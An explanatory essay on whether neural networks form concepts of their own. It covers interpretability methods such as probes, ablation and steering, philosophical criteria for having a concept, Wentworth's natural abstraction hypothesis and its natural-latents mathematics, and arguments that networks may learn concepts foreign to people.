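# Human abstractions and whether AI systems can form their own concepts

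## What it means for a network to have a concept

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It passes each input through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and during training an algorithm adjusts the numbers in that chain (the weights) until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers choose the task, the examples and the layout of the network, but they do not choose what the trained network computes between input and output. Working that out has become a research field. Some of what researchers have found looks much like the concepts people use. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about how close the resemblance is, and about whether a network can also form a concept that nobody gave it.

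Here, a concept is a reusable way of grouping things, which a mind or system applies to new cases and uses to draw inferences. A person with the concept "dog" can recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog and will expect it to eat, bark and perhaps bite. An abstraction is a summary that drops most detail and keeps what matters for some range of predictions or tasks. A metro map, for example, drops the streets and keeps the order of the stations. "Abstraction" can also mean the act of forming such a summary.

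### Three questions about a dog sorter

Suppose a network trains on photographs that people have labelled "dog" or "not dog", then correctly labels 99% of new ones. The question of whether it has the concept "dog" combines several questions.

One question is whether the grouping inside the network matches what people mean by the word. High accuracy is not enough to show that it does. If nearly every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, the network may respond to a mixture of fur and lawn, which would identify dogs in a park but miss a dog on a sofa. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) disputed the popular argument that networks must have developed human concepts because they now do tasks for which people rely on those concepts. He doubted that human concepts are so natural that a network has to learn exactly those, and thought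 networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A non-human concept is one that a system uses and that no existing human concept matches closely.

A separate question is whether a network originated a concept, meaning that it formed the concept without copying it from someone who has it. The dog sorter did not originate "dog", because people chose the category and supplied the labels. But those labels cover only the whole animal, and image networks also develop detectors for things the labels don't mention. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traced the connections inside one image network and found a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. If nobody labelled snouts for the network, it has a fair claim to have originated "snout", even though people already had the concept. The claim is harder to make for language models, the systems behind chatbots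 such as ChatGPT, because they learn from text by people who already had the concepts and put them into words.

A concept can be new to the system or new to people. "Snout" was new to the system because the network did not have it before training. A concept is new to people only if no person has had it before, which is a much harder standard to meet. The dog sorter would have to group photographs by, say, a pattern in the fur that no breeder or vet had ever identified.

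### Layers, activations and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer contains many units, often called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple function. These outputs are the layer's activations. When the network processes a photograph, a layer with 2,000 units produces a list of 2,000 numbers, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Researchers usually picture this list as a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions.

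Many units in a network respond to several unrelated things, so a single unit often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, therefore analyzes networks in terms of features. A feature is a component of a representation that responds to one kind of content. Often it is a direction in the activation space. The further a point lies along the "dog" direction, for example, the more strongly the network represents the input as involving a dog. The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space.

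### A probe in two dimensions

A toy layer with two units shows how researchers find such a direction. Here are its activations for four photographs, with two sums alongside.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − Unit 2 | Unit 1 + Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, bright light | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Dog, dim light | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat, bright light | 3 | 5 | −2 | 8 |
| Cat, dim light | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

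Neither unit alone separates the dogs from the cats. On unit 1, the dim dog scores 2, which is above the dim cat but below the bright cat, so no cut-off works. No cut-off works on unit 2 either. The sum of the two units tracks brightness, but their difference separates the animals because it is positive for both dogs and negative for both cats.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the score predicts the labels of a set of labeled examples. With two activations, training could produce w = (1, −1) and b = 0, with a positive score meaning "dog". A new photograph with activations (6, 4) scores 6 − 4 = 2, so the probe classifies it as a dog. If the probe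 also correctly classifies photographs it was not trained on, the layer carries information about dogs in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### From reading a concept to showing its use

The same layer could also be part of a different network, trained to sort bright photographs from dim ones. This network's later layers compute the answer from the sum of the two units and ignore the difference, which is left over from earlier processing. The dog probe works equally well here because the activations are the same as before, even though the network's output doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a dog.

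Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that is only correlated with the concept, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A complex enough probe can also learn the classification by itself, even from noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones provides very little evidence that the network itself represents the concept.

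To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the activations while the network is running and watch the output. They can, for instance, delete the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

For the bright dog, h·w and w·w are both 2, so the formula subtracts (1, −1) from (5, 3) and leaves (4, 4). The bright cat, at (3, 5), also ends up at (4, 4). No later layer can distinguish the two, so the dog sorter does no better than chance. The brightness sorter still works because the coordinates still sum to 8. Deletion gives clearer evidence when behaviour breaks than when it survives, because a large network may hold the same information elsewhere.

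In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations instead of deleting one. They multiply the direction v by a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. A common choice for v is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. In the example above, the average is (3.5, 2) for dogs and (2, 3.5) for cats, so v = (1.5, −1.5). With α = 1, the bright cat moves from (3, 5) to (4.5, 3.5), its score rises from −2 to 1, and the dog sorter classifies it as a dog. The brightness sorter again gives the same answer.

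*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known demonstration by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to images of it. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

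Steering can also fail where a probe succeeds. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studies how Google's language model Gemma chooses between risky and safe options. A linear probe distinguished whether an earlier gain or loss was realized or unrealized, and it worked beyond the prompts used to build it. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's choices. Pushing the opposite way did not reverse them either, which counts against the explanation that the push was too weak.

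Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truth in another Gemma model, instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary). Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is a small preprint about one probe in one model, so the percentages may not hold for other probes or models, but it shows that even a probe that draws on features affecting the model's answers can also rely on features the model hardly uses.

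Any large push may disturb a network, whatever its direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that governs which language a model writes in, therefore uses random pushes of the same size as a control. A push may also produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way, for example by shifting several features together. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence that a representation influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the network produces that behaviour.

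### Criteria for having a concept

Philosophers have long debated what it takes to have a concept, or to represent anything at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state must carry information about the thing it stands for, and the system must use that information in its later processing. Researchers use probes to test the first condition and interventions to test the second. In the paper's example, they can read from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and when they erase that information, the model gets worse at choosing "is" or "are".

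Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees, one could say that it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Calling its response to a bee a mistake requires a standard, and many philosophers use the state's function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do. Suppose the dog sorter labels a wolf as a dog. If the probe also gives "dog" for the wolf, and shifting the activations back across the line corrects the label, the error probably came from how the network represented the animal rather than from a later step.

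A fairly simple detector could meet these conditions, but a concept is supposed to do more. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tests some of the further requirements. The tests are based on the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes in the mind. The test pictures fell into 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick", and each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge.

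To test sorting, Lovering and Pavlick changed one attribute of a picture, held the rest fixed and checked whether the label changed as it should. To test new cases, they trained a probe for an attribute such as "horizontal" on some classes and tried it on others. To test whether the parts of a combination were separable, they erased one attribute and checked whether the others survived. The networks did well on these three tests. They did not pass the fourth, which checked whether erasing an attribute made a network unable to tell apart the classes that depend on it. Lovering and Pavlick left the question open, partly because their erasing tool removed only one direction at a time and could not remove information stored in a nonlinear form.

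Language requires a greater ability to combine concepts. Anyone who understands "the dog bit the man" also understands "the man bit the dog", even if they have never seen that sentence before. According to Millière and Buckner, transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) score almost perfectly on artificial tests that put known words into familiar sentence structures. In tests from 2022, transformers failed almost completely when the structure was new. Later researchers traced part of that failure to quirks of the tests, and the models did significantly better once those quirks were removed.

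Another criterion for having a concept is the ability to draw inferences from it. Someone who learns that the shape under the table is a dog also learns that it breathes and was once a puppy. A network whose only outputs are "dog" and "not dog" cannot show that it makes such inferences, so by this criterion it has at most a thin concept of a dog. A language model can produce thousands of them, but it is hard to say what kind of step it uses to do so. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea between steps that depend on particular content, as when "cat" follows "curiosity killed the", and steps that apply the same procedure whatever the content, as a rule of logic does. One transformer, trained to follow chains of assignments between variables in small programs, moved during training from content-dependent shortcuts to a general procedure. In ordinary language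 models, the two kinds of processing seem to coexist and sometimes conflict. Like people, these models reason better when the valid conclusion is also believable.

In humans these abilities mostly develop together, so a child who can pick out dogs can usually say something about them too. A network may have some of these abilities without the others. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes borrowing the tests that scientists devised for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. The speaker contends that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that this mismatch may reveal parts of what "concept" means that earlier work overlooked. An abstract is not data, but the proposal is a sensible warning against assuming that a network that passes one test would pass the others.

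### What a deflationary and a generous reader require

Deflationary readers of this evidence hold that networks match statistical patterns without understanding what the patterns are about. The cruder version of this view, which likens a language model to a giant table of word counts, is hard to maintain now that researchers have found features that respond to the same thing across many languages. More careful deflationists, as Millière and Buckner describe them, accept that networks handle cases similar to their training examples but require reliable success on dissimilar cases, including familiar problems in unfamiliar wording. Some also require a connection between words and the things they stand for, which they think training on text cannot supply. Deflationists give little weight to the discovery of a feature that responds to dogs, because any system that compresses its data well will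 contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and they think such a correlation is not enough for a concept.

Beckmann and Queloz take a permissive view. They count a feature as a functional analogue of a human concept if it responds to a thing in its different forms, responds most strongly to that thing rather than to similar ones, plays a causal role in the system's behaviour, and can be applied correctly or incorrectly by some standard. They argue that training can supply this standard because it selects internal states for their contribution to success. They do not require the network to work like a brain, and they accept that it also uses cruder mechanisms and that some of its features correspond to no human concept.

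A generous reader and a deflationary reader can disagree about the same experiment. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the position on the board from its activations, and when the researchers flipped a square in that internal board, the model's next move changed to one that was legal in the altered position. A generous reader will say that the model has a concept of the board. Later work suggested, however, that the model computes the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. A deflationary reader who requires a single coherent grasp of the game will say that the model lacks one.

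More experiments can only partly close this gap. Researchers can measure whether a network copes with cases far from its training, but no probe can settle whether text alone can connect a word to its object, because that depends on which theory of meaning one holds. Millière and Buckner reject the argument that because a model was trained to predict the next word, predicting words is all it can be doing. That argument confuses the task a system was trained on with what the system does.

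### Four views

Four views recur in the literature on where a network's concepts come from and how closely they match human ones. Some researchers hold that different minds, human or artificial, converge on the same concepts because the world favours certain summaries. In one proposal, these are called natural latents, summary variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from almost any one part. Others hold that networks form concepts foreign to people, even when their answers agree with human ones. A third group thinks today's systems only reuse concepts found in human data. A fourth group disagrees, holding that learning, especially when combined with search through many possibilities, can produce concepts that no person had before.

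## The view that different minds converge on the same concepts

People from distant cultures can usually learn each other's words for "tree" or "dog", and an image network can develop a snout detector without anyone labelling snouts. One explanation is that some groupings are more useful than others for predicting the world, so anything that learns about the world tends to find them. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has developed this idea since about 2020 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two minds with different internal models can translate each other's concepts.

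### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis combines three claims, and someone could accept one while rejecting the others. One is Wentworth's claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away, in space or in time, is much smaller than a full description. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. One of Wentworth's main reasons is chaos. When balls bounce around in a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow with each collision until the starting arrangement no longer helps to predict the later one. The collisions leave only a few quantities unchanged, such as the number of balls and their total energy.

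In an early computer test of this claim, Wentworth generated a random network of linked variables and picked two distant regions of 110 variables each. Three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, captured the correlations between the regions. This result supports the claim for one simple kind of system, but it is not evidence about human concepts, because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network.

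Wentworth claims that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. The main evidence is how quickly children learn words. A hundred objects can be divided into "dax" and "not dax" in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and each labelled example rules out only half of those remaining, so a child who considered every division would need all hundred labels. A child who started with about a thousand plausible groupings would need around ten. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so Wentworth and Lorell argue that they must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear the word. This shows that people share a short list of candidate meanings, but the list could come from their shared brain design rather than from the world.

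The boldest claim is that many kinds of mind, including neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. No mind can track everything, and Wentworth expects most minds to need similar predictions. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. A robot avoiding the cat would need the same information. The claim concerns what a system represents internally, so two systems that give identical answers could still count against it if their internal representations differ.

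Wentworth expects some minds to have concepts that others lack. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface may have no concept of a tree. But he expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete. One mind may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but few will track an arbitrary product of the two. On this view, an AI system could form a concept new to people, and people could then learn it as islanders learn "snow" on their first trip to the mountains. Wentworth makes an exception for concepts too large to fit in a human brain, which a system with far more computing power might use.

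It is less clear which minds the claim covers. In 2023 Wentworth's working answer was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, a description meant to include both evolved brains and trained networks. With a boundary this loose, a claim about "most" minds is hard to refute, because a supporter can always call a counterexample an exception.

Wentworth at first thought there was about a 70% chance that the hypothesis was true and covered the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. In December 2021 he raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves natural abstractions, because values differ so much between cultures. He has also lost confidence in some of the mathematics. In 2022 he reported a proof that, once the abstraction is known, the remaining details of a system follow a simple statistical form. The proof was wrong,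 and by 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

### Natural latents

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two people can make identical predictions from quite different internal models. Agreement about predictions therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about concepts. Wentworth and Lorell ask what extra conditions would guarantee it.

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each hold a probabilistic model of the same environment. The environment has at least two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of patches, but each explains the patches with their own latent variable, Λ (lambda), a quantity in the model that they don't observe directly but that accounts for what they do observe.

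A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, meaning that the parts are independent once the latent is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If the frame's colour is the only thing the two patches have in common, colour is a mediator, meaning that someone who already knows the frame is red learns nothing about one patch by looking at the other.

The second condition is redundancy, meaning that each part is enough to recover the latent:

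H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i

H is entropy, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing part i. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the exact case, ε is zero and either patch reveals the colour with certainty.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. The full contents of the first patch are a mediator, because someone who has seen that patch cannot learn more about it from the other one. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because anyone can recover it without looking at either patch. Finding something informative that meets both conditions is much harder. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium does so, at least approximately. It is redundant because a thermometer gives the same reading in any chunk of the gas, and it is a mediator because, once it is known, the motions of molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant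 chunk.

### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redundant latent, meaning that either part reveals it exactly, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty left about it. So anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′.

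The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by ε_red bits, then for two parts

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and is the bicycle's colour, while Bob's is the batch of paint the factory used. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's, and a person who knows the paint batch can work out the colour. The same would be true of any other latent Bob might use, as long as it fully explained the connection between the patches. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

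Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the whole of either patch as his latent, because each is a mediator. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make, her latent must be recoverable from either patch alone, which is the redundancy condition. Therefore, only natural latents provide this guarantee.

The same reasoning would apply to successive scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world using a natural latent, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are connected, the old concept can be computed from the new ones. Temperature survived the discovery of molecules in this way. The theorem establishes only that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell say it remains hard to work out which words refer to which latents.

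### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias p, the probability that it lands heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are the two parts, and the bias is the candidate latent.

Each batch gives a close estimate of the bias. The share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/1000), which is at most 0.016, so about 95% of the time the share is within roughly 0.03 of p. Both batches therefore give nearly the same estimate, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly. Someone who knows that p is 0.62 expects about 620 heads in the second batch, whether the first contained 600 or 640.

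A thousand flips cannot determine the bias to three decimal places, so redundancy is never perfect. Rounding the bias to one decimal place makes it easier to recover but weakens mediation. Biases of 0.56 and 0.64 both round to 0.6, so even for someone who knows the rounded bias, 640 heads in the first batch is a reason to expect more than 600 in the second.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a cruder quantity, the median of the first batch, which for coin flips is whether heads or tails came up more often. One can nearly always work this out from the second batch too, except when the bias is close to one half. The bias has a 6% chance of being within 0.03 of one half, and in that range heads and tails are about equally likely to be the majority in the first batch, which leaves about one bit of uncertainty. That suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation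 gives 0.058. Since the bias mediates exactly, the theorem's bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

A physicist might model the same coin by how its metal is distributed and never use the word "bias". If that model fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, it must also determine which side came up more often in the first batch, with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average.

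The example works partly because of how it divides the flips. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so if each of the 2,000 flips counted as a separate part, the bias would not be redundant. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks, which usually gives much better error bounds.

### Natural latents outside the textbook

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains why with two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information, which corresponds to redundancy, counts only what both observers can work out with certainty, each from their own data. Wyner common information, which corresponds to mediation, is the least information that would make the two sets of data independent once it is known.

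If two random bits always match, their Gács–Körner and Wyner information both equal one bit, and the shared bit is an exact natural latent. If the bits match only 99% of the time, Gács–Körner information falls to zero, because neither observer can be certain of anything about the other's bit, while Wyner information stays at about 0.99 bits. A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), therefore describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects", meaning a randomly chosen system would almost never contain one.

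The approximate version of the theory is therefore the one that matters in practice. Early results on natural abstractions mostly concerned infinite distances, which was a serious weakness. A gear's rotation matters across a room, but noise erases its effects long before they could matter in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023, and *Natural Latents: The Math* presents the newer framework as handling approximation well.

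Good approximate latents exist for gases, dice and systems in which one property persists while everything else gets scrambled. In these examples, one hidden quantity usually governs many similar parts. Everyday concepts often fit this pattern less well. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on a bedroom floor are an instance of "three", but nobody could recover the number from the bottle alone. Perhaps "three" is a natural latent over many collections of three things, but then someone would have to explain why those collections belong together.

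Colour raises a similar problem. Any patch of a red marker shows that the marker is red, and the same is true of a red car, but this does not explain why both count as the same redness. That question motivated the post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), which proves that a suitably robust latent for a mixture of situations is also natural in each of them. The post leaves the application to redness for later.

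Social concepts are harder still for this view. "Justice" probably depends on human instincts and history as well as on the situations it describes, so a mind with a different past might divide those situations differently. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural because influential people use it. Once courts and contracts rely on a legal idea, it has effects in many places, and an outside observer would need the idea to predict them. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* raised another difficulty, that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. Whether a promise was sincere might be an example.

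One way to extend the theory is to relax its redundancy condition. A comment on *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* (2025) gives the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. Once someone has seen the mirror, they learn almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, and vice versa, but neither observation is enough to determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a latent meets the relaxed condition, some latent also meets the strict one. They announced a proof, then added a note to the forum version of *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a "fatal flaw". About a year after the original post, they announced a new proof.

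Tests of this view also risk being circular. A researcher can easily start from the concept "dog", choose parts that dogs have in common, and then find that "dog" is natural over those parts. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* contrasted this with the history of thermodynamics, which began with the puzzling fact that heat can move things and arrived at its central concepts later. A convincing test would choose the parts without reference to the concept and check whether the concept still emerged.

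Whether a system contains redundancy can depend on how it is divided into parts. Suppose two particles are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. If the parts are the positions of the two particles, either one reveals the side. If a physicist instead describes the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that physical influence travels locally, which favours dividing the world into neighbouring regions. That is a reasonable answer for a gear or a tree, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because physicists often use centres of mass, and it gives little help with parts that have no location, such as the clauses of an argument. Some critics go further and argue that useful abstractions depend on the observer's purposes.

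### The cost of small disagreements

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. But it also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which a person and a network never will, and even small differences between their predictions can make the theorem's conclusion fail badly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample.

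In one example, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and copies its input to its output. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and produces noise. Each assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the other being right. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because she expects both the input and the output to reveal it. Bob's is empty, because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Both latents meet the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

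KL divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two sets of predictions. It is the average amount of evidence needed to tell which set is right. Here it is only about 50 bits, which seems small for a system of this size. But agents with such similar predictions can still have very different latents. In this case the latents differ by a million bits, and a longer message would increase the difference.

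Some readers doubted that this was a defect. They argued that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, though it contains far less information than a brain. They also pointed out that Alice and Bob have very different expectations, since one expects a perfect copy and the other expects noise. This seems right about the example, but the theory still needs another measure of closeness that could show whether a particular person and a particular network agree well enough to translate between their concepts.

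One partial fix is to build each agent's latent by resampling, which means drawing a fresh copy of each part from that agent's own model, given the other parts. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. A July 2024 addition to the post proved a general bound for this method, but the bound gets looser as the number of parts grows. In the 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reply still acknowledged that the theorem was not robust to approximate agreement, but mentioned other ways to partly get around the problem.

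### From the theorem to trained networks

None of this shows that a trained network represents natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell intuitively expect that many will, for two reasons. When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should benefit from keeping that latent and discarding the rest. It is also the largest redundant latent, so tracking it should help a system that must cope with missing or damaged inputs. Wentworth hoped eventually to prove that selection or training pushes systems towards natural abstractions.

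The theorem applies directly to a network that predicts X₂ from X₁ as well as possible and passes all the information it uses through a single layer. That layer's activations are a mediator, because once they are known, the rest of X₁ adds no information about X₂. The activations therefore determine every natural latent over the two parts.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the raw input also determines those latents. A photograph contains all the information needed to tell whether it shows a dog, but nobody would say the pixels have the concept of a dog. The theorem concerns only whether the information is present, not how hard it is to extract. In principle, a layer could hold a latent the way an encrypted file holds a letter, with all the information present but no feasible way to recover it. A probe would then find nothing, and later layers could not use the latent. Wentworth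 agreed in 2023 that the theory needed an account of how systems encode abstractions, and said he had begun working on one.

As evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell mention interpretable features inside networks, the success of merging separately trained networks, and the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that different networks are converging on similar representations. Findings like these fit the natural abstraction hypothesis but do not test its distinctive claim. Researchers can find a direction for "tree" in a network without checking that trees meet the two conditions, or that the network has the direction because they do.

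*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023) comes closer to the mathematics by training a network on pairs of images that shared some properties and differed in others. The training objective rewarded the network for separating the shared properties from the differing ones, and it learned meaningful features of both kinds. The experiment shows that a network can extract common information when trained to do so, but ordinary image classifiers and language models are not trained with such an objective.

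Wentworth planned more direct tests. In 2021 he described his goal as a kind of thermometer for abstractions, a tool that would list the natural abstractions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with the concepts of people and trained networks. As a smaller project, he suggested simulating some physical objects, calculating how each particle's final position depends on every starting position, and checking whether the main patterns matched the objects a person would see. Someone who tried this with a simple particle simulation found that the calculated values grew extremely large, possibly because the particles' small movements were chaotic even though the objects looked stable.

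By 2023 there had been no major experiment. Wentworth had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, using an older version of the theory. He defended the delay by arguing that without the right definitions it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. That is a fair reason to do theory first, but it also means the theorems cannot replace the missing evidence. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the programme has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time. Most of the outputs it lists are theoretical, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

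A direct test would start with two parts of a real environment and a latent that meets both conditions with small measured errors. Researchers would then look for that latent in a network's activations and change it to see whether the network's predictions about one part, given the other, changed as expected. They would also need an unnatural latent that was just as easy to compute, to check that the network was more likely to use the natural one. A network trained on raw video or sensor readings would provide a better test than one trained on captions or books, because training on human writing strongly favours learning the writers' categories. A model trained that way could match human concepts even if the world did not favour them.

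## The view that networks form concepts foreign to people

People who doubt that minds converge on the same concepts think the useful summary of a thing depends on who is using it. A gear's angle of rotation is a good summary for an engineer, but a scrap dealer needs its weight and the price of steel. A neural network differs from a person in its inputs, its task and which computations are easy for it, so on this view it could give the same answers as people while grouping things in ways no person would recognise.

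### Concepts depend on the observer

In the forum post *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic of Wentworth's hypothesis argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost always because the systems are alike. The critic changes one thing about one of two systems that observe the same world, and asks whether they would still form the same concepts. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue.

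Different goals can have the same effect. The critic imagines a board of six by six squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half, so a short program for A needs to track only which half the cursor is in. Player B scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the central four-by-four block, so a short program for B needs the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead. Each half of the board contains ten rim squares and eight central ones, so A's concepts don't help B tell whether a square is on the rim.

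Memory also matters, because a program with plenty of it could list the right action for each of the 36 squares separately and play perfectly without any concept of halves.

People also divide the same world differently. Russian speakers have separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. A botanist, who cares about how plants reproduce, classes a tomato as a fruit, while a cook, who cares about flavour, treats it as a vegetable. The gap between people and honeybees is much wider. Bees respond to a dance that signals distant nectar, and people came to understand it only after scientists curious about bees' behaviour had studied it for years. The critic objects to describing this as minds "naturally" converging.

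In a reply beneath the post, Wentworth agreed that two systems must deal with much the same environment, but denied that they need similar senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also denied that the systems need similar goals, and said that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis. He does require that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and that the system acquire them. He expects a narrower system to use only some of the natural abstractions.

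He added that a system could in principle do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level. But this might take exponentially more computation, so he expects almost all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions. Another commenter imagined both players on the same board, where Player A would have to predict B's moves and would need "rim" and "centre" to do it. The same commenter noted that people have measured length in metres, yards and cubits. The units are conventions, but they all had the concept of distance.

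These replies are persuasive for systems that face a wide range of problems, including the behaviour of other agents. They give much less reason to expect convergence in a network with one narrow task, such as sorting photographs into ten classes, and much of the evidence for foreign concepts comes from such networks.

### Grue

Even two observers with the same senses and goals could draw different conclusions from the same data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green before some time t, say the start of 2040, or blue after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds after t. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies this puzzle to neural networks.

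Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards", and would think "green" was the word with a date in it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of description. Quine offered the more reassuring explanation that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity, because ancestors who tracked useful properties were more likely to survive.

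A network has no such ancestors. Countless groupings fit all its training examples but differ on other cases, so its layout, size and training algorithm help determine which one it learns. Buckner pointed out that Quine's argument justifies trusting the human sense of similarity only as a practical starting point. The argument does not show that groupings people find unnatural would predict any worse.

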